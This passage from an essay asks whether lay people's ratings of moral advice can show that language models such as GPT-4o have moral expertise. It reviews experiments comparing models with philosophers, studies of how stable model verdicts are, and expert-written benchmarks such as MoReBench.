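The best defence of the second premise is that no better measure is available. Moral questions have no agreed list of answers like the one a maths teacher uses to mark an exam. In their 2026 paper, Kilov and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, which is that human judgment is therefore "the best available proxy" and that most people are competent moral reasoners, particularly when a case is fairly clear.

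But the letters in The Ethicist seldom have an agreed answer, and this does less to defend the ratings than it seems to. If no moral advice is better than any other, moral expertise does not exist, a point Peter Singer made in *Moral Experts* (1972), and GPT-4o can't have it. If some advice is better, most people could still be wrong about which. So the ratings are evidence of moral expertise only if good moral advice exists and ordinary readers can usually recognise it.

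This is plausible to some extent, because judging is often easier than doing. A diner can tell that a soup is good without being able to cook it, and a reader may recognize that a consideration is important even if she would never have thought of it. But she will probably not notice a consideration that the adviser left out.

Thilo Hagendorff, who thinks LLMs reason morally far better than the average person, told Scientific American that people can learn from only so many books and social experiences, whereas an LLM "basically knows the Internet". If he is right, LLMs have moral expertise however people rate their advice. But knowing what people say about moral questions is different from being good at them, though wide knowledge surely helps an adviser. In their 2025 paper, Kilov and colleagues imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. It would reproduce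 people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

Gary Marcus objected to the ratings themselves, telling Scientific American that someone who reads a column quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. He called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average crowd worker's judgment is more reliable than Appiah's. Singer's essay supports this objection. Singer argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge and time.

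Averaging many people's ratings can make up for hasty judgments only when their mistakes differ from person to person. Suppose each rating is the sum of the advice's true quality, a bias that all raters share, and a random individual error. Averaging 900 independent ratings shrinks the typical random error by a factor of √900 = 30 but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If most readers overrate polished prose, adding more raters will not correct for it.

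Marcus's objection shows that the second premise needs evidence. It doesn't show that the raters chose the wrong adviser, because their haste could have hurt GPT-4o's ratings as much as Appiah's.

### Verdicts, reasons and understanding

Whether raters can recognise good moral advice also depends on what makes it good. Advice might be good because it reaches the right verdict or because it gives good reasons. The second standard is closer to how philosophers judge each other. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, says that practical ethics consists of producing and assessing arguments, and that teachers do not grade essays on whether they agree with them.

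Singer's best-known argument is an example. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most do not condemn people who fail to save children in poor countries at a similar cost. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict. A teacher could reject his conclusion and still give the argument a high mark. But raters who have to say whether advice is "correct" may mark it down because it exposes a conflict in their own beliefs.

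Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes a set of abilities that an adviser can also have, which she calls moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in her own words, and reason from the explanation to the verdict and back. She can also do this in similar cases.

An adviser might tell you to return a borrowed ladder on Saturday because you promised to. Both the advice and the reason are right. If he understands the reason, he can also tell you what to do if the owner turns up drunk on Friday night and wants the ladder to climb onto his roof. An adviser who has only learned that people should keep promises might tell you to hand it over.

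*The Ethicist*'s 50 dilemmas were separate problems rather than variations on one, so ratings of the replies are good evidence about the verdicts and stated reasons but much weaker evidence about understanding. Philosophers also disagree about what moral understanding is. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that it is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills overlooks the importance of first-hand experience. If such experience is important, a language model has a disadvantage that ratings of its prose would not reveal.

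Hills notes that moral experts are hard to find because none are accredited or universally recognised, but she adds that a person seeking advice only needs someone who is right about the question at hand. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that most believe in moral expertise, though they disagree about what it consists of and have an obvious interest in whether it exists. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) argues that philosophers are useful because they help people make more informed choices, even if people still disagree about how to weigh the costs and benefits. Testing an adviser by that standard would mean asking people what they had learned from the advice, not how correct they found it.

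### What happened when lay people rated philosophers

The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In the first, which used published vignettes, the six language models did at least as well as lay people. But the models might have seen the vignettes in training, and, unlike in real problems, the writers had already picked out the facts that matter. The researchers wanted to test *moral sensitivity*, the ability to pick out which facts of a situation matter morally.

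For the second experiment, the researchers therefore took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and add irrelevant details. An independent expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. The same six models, 22 new lay people and 12 professional philosophers answered them. Then 586 people, mostly in Britain, compared the answers in pairs.

The table shows how well each adviser identified the morally important facts, in log-odds relative to the lay answers. Zero means as good as the lay answers, and a dash means no significant difference.

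| | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 |
| Philosophers | not tested | – |

Three of the six models did worse than lay people on the new vignettes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score implies that a rater would prefer its answer to the lay one about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at judging how much each fact mattered. No model differed significantly from lay people at connecting facts to reasons or reaching a clear conclusion. Gemini did well at identifying what further information would help.

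GPT-4o was no worse than lay people at any of this, but it was no longer clearly better at spotting what mattered. GPT-4o had also edited the stories, which may have made them easier for it in particular. The added details may not explain the whole drop in the models' scores, because the lay writers, the raters and the vignettes all changed between the experiments.

The result for the philosophers is more important here. Lay raters scored them no higher than lay people on any of the five aspects of moral reasoning. If the philosophers were in fact no better, then moral philosophers have no special skill on everyday problems like these, and the fact that GPT-4o matched one of them in 2025 is no evidence of its expertise. If they were better and the raters couldn't tell, then the second premise is false, at least for raters like these. The argument for GPT-4o's expertise depends on both an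 ethicist who is better than ordinary people and raters who can recognize this, and this experiment found no sign of that combination.

The experiment was small, however, and the way the researchers chose the human answers may have hidden a real difference between philosophers and lay people. For each vignette they kept only the best answer from each group, choosing from about five lay answers but only three by philosophers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of five answers is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the group's mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above. The selection could have given the lay people an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations. The models' answers were also compared with unusually good lay answers, which makes their success in the first experiment more impressive and their failures in the second less notable.

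Kilov and colleagues did not control for style either, and the raters did not agree very much. For a typical pair of answers, about 73% of raters chose the more popular one. Each pair had only about eight raters, though, and if eight people chose by tossing coins, the larger group would average 5.09 people, or 64%. As Kilov and colleagues say, the raters agreed more than chance would predict, but the ratings of any single answer are very noisy.

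### Newer models and irrelevant details

Those six models are now old, and in July 2026 the same group published a more optimistic study of eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write vignettes and kept 1,000 of them, on subjects from family life to the treatment of outsiders. They added distractions: an emotional story before the vignette, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Each model listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distractions.

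The researchers didn't ask anyone to judge whether the lists were right. They measured how similar the two lists were. A program turns each piece of text into a long series of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers each, the arrows (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a similarity of

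(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96,

where 5 is the length of each arrow. For every feature in one list, the program finds the closest match in the other, and then averages these scores.

The models' average similarity scores were between 0.80 and 0.86. For comparison, a model's answers to two unrelated cases had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The models often changed how many features they named, but they named mostly the same ones. A much smaller model scored far lower, so the measure can detect failure.

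This is good evidence that irrelevant details do not easily distract newer models. But moral sensitivity requires more than stability. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would be perfectly stable. It could reply "honesty, harm and fairness" each time without identifying what was special about any case.

An average can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists five features of a case, and after a distraction it repeats four exactly but omits the fifth. If the closest match to the missing feature scores 0.6, the average is (4 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.92, higher than any of the models' actual averages. Yet the fifth feature might be the one that decides the case, like the manager's role in the expenses scheme that only Carla discovered.

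Other studies have found less stability in verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four older models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about what one would expect from the models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Some of that may be reasonable, since a person might also be more suspicious of a story told by someone defending himself. Two ways of arranging the same request produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, which is harder to excuse.

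In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, reversing the order of the options changed how the model ranked moral values or where its ranking broke down. The models answered without reasoning first, and people show order effects too, so this doesn't prove the models are worse than people. But a model can identify the same facts every time and still weigh them differently.

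### Good answers and the ability behind them

Even if the second premise were true, giving good advice would still be different from having the skill that reliably produces it. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, producing appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. Commenting on research of this kind, including comparisons with The Ethicist, May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

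Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence. One is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "facsimile problem". They therefore recommend testing models on strange cases that no model has seen.

Another difficulty is that many considerations can change a moral verdict. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the model's verdict. A model that ignored every change could pass a test that only added distractions, but it would fail this one.

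The third problem is that moral views differ between cultures, so a single set of right answers may not suit everyone. Cleverly designed questions will not solve this, and Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

Someone who wants advice might not care how the model arrived at it, as long as the advice is good. Haas and colleagues answer that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many situations. That is a sensible reason to care about competence in a system that will advise millions of people, because nobody can check every reply. It matters less for judging a single reply that you can read and evaluate yourself.

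In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) examined 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, often the opinions of crowd workers. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was within reasonable bounds, and only 3 tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

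They argue that combining people's opinions does not produce a moral truth to test against, because the combined opinion can be inconsistent even when each person's opinions are consistent. Suppose three people discuss whether Tom must keep a friend's secret, and all agree that he must if he promised to and the promise still binds him.

| | Did he promise? | Would a promise still bind him? | Must he keep the secret? |
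|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority thinks that Tom promised and that the promise would still bind him, but also that he needn't keep the secret. No individual holds all three views. The 2025 study averaged ratings of whole pieces of advice, so it could not produce this particular contradiction. But the example counts against treating a crowd's combined judgment as that of one sensible person.

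Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts are acceptable, its reasons are adequate, it treats similar cases consistently and its mistakes are understandable. Appiah and GPT-4o could both pass this test while giving opposite advice. Snoswell and colleagues still call the comparative moral Turing test a promising development.

### Criteria written by experts

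Another way to test reasoning is to have experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular person's interests, or to avoid harmful advice. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and the important criteria count for more.

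This method separates the quality of reasoning from its conclusion better than lay ratings do. The researchers had experts write low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning on 30 dilemmas, and the scores distinguished the three levels. High-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions scored 0.53 and 0.55, an insignificant difference. By contrast, the lay ratings that Landes and colleagues collected depended heavily on what the advice recommended.

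The researchers scored the models' written-out thinking, which met roughly four-fifths of the criteria about avoiding harm but only about half of those about weighing considerations against each other. The scores had almost no correlation with the models' popularity on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. This suggests that people's preferences may be a poor guide to moral reasoning, but the evidence is weak because those votes cover all kinds of questions and a comparison of about 14 models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

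Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* underrates the models. When they asked models to write criteria instead of answering the dilemmas, the best models included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After models rewrote these criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The complaint about the criteria seems fair, because even the experts' own high-quality reasoning scored far below a perfect 1. A model can therefore miss many criteria and still reason well. But broader criteria are easier for a poor answer to meet, and the higher scores would mean more if the new criteria still separated good reasoning from bad. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, included 81% of the philosophers' points, not far behind Claude Opus 4.6 with 89%. If a model this weak can list most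 of the relevant considerations, moral expertise probably depends more on deciding which of them matter most.

Researchers could use this method to test the second premise directly. Philosophers would write criteria for a set of new letters to The Ethicist before seeing any replies, and other philosophers would use them to score Appiah's and a model's replies without knowing who wrote them. Lay people would rate the same replies. If their ratings correlated with the philosophers' scores, even among replies with similar styles and conclusions, that would be good reason to think lay people can recognise moral expertise when they read it.
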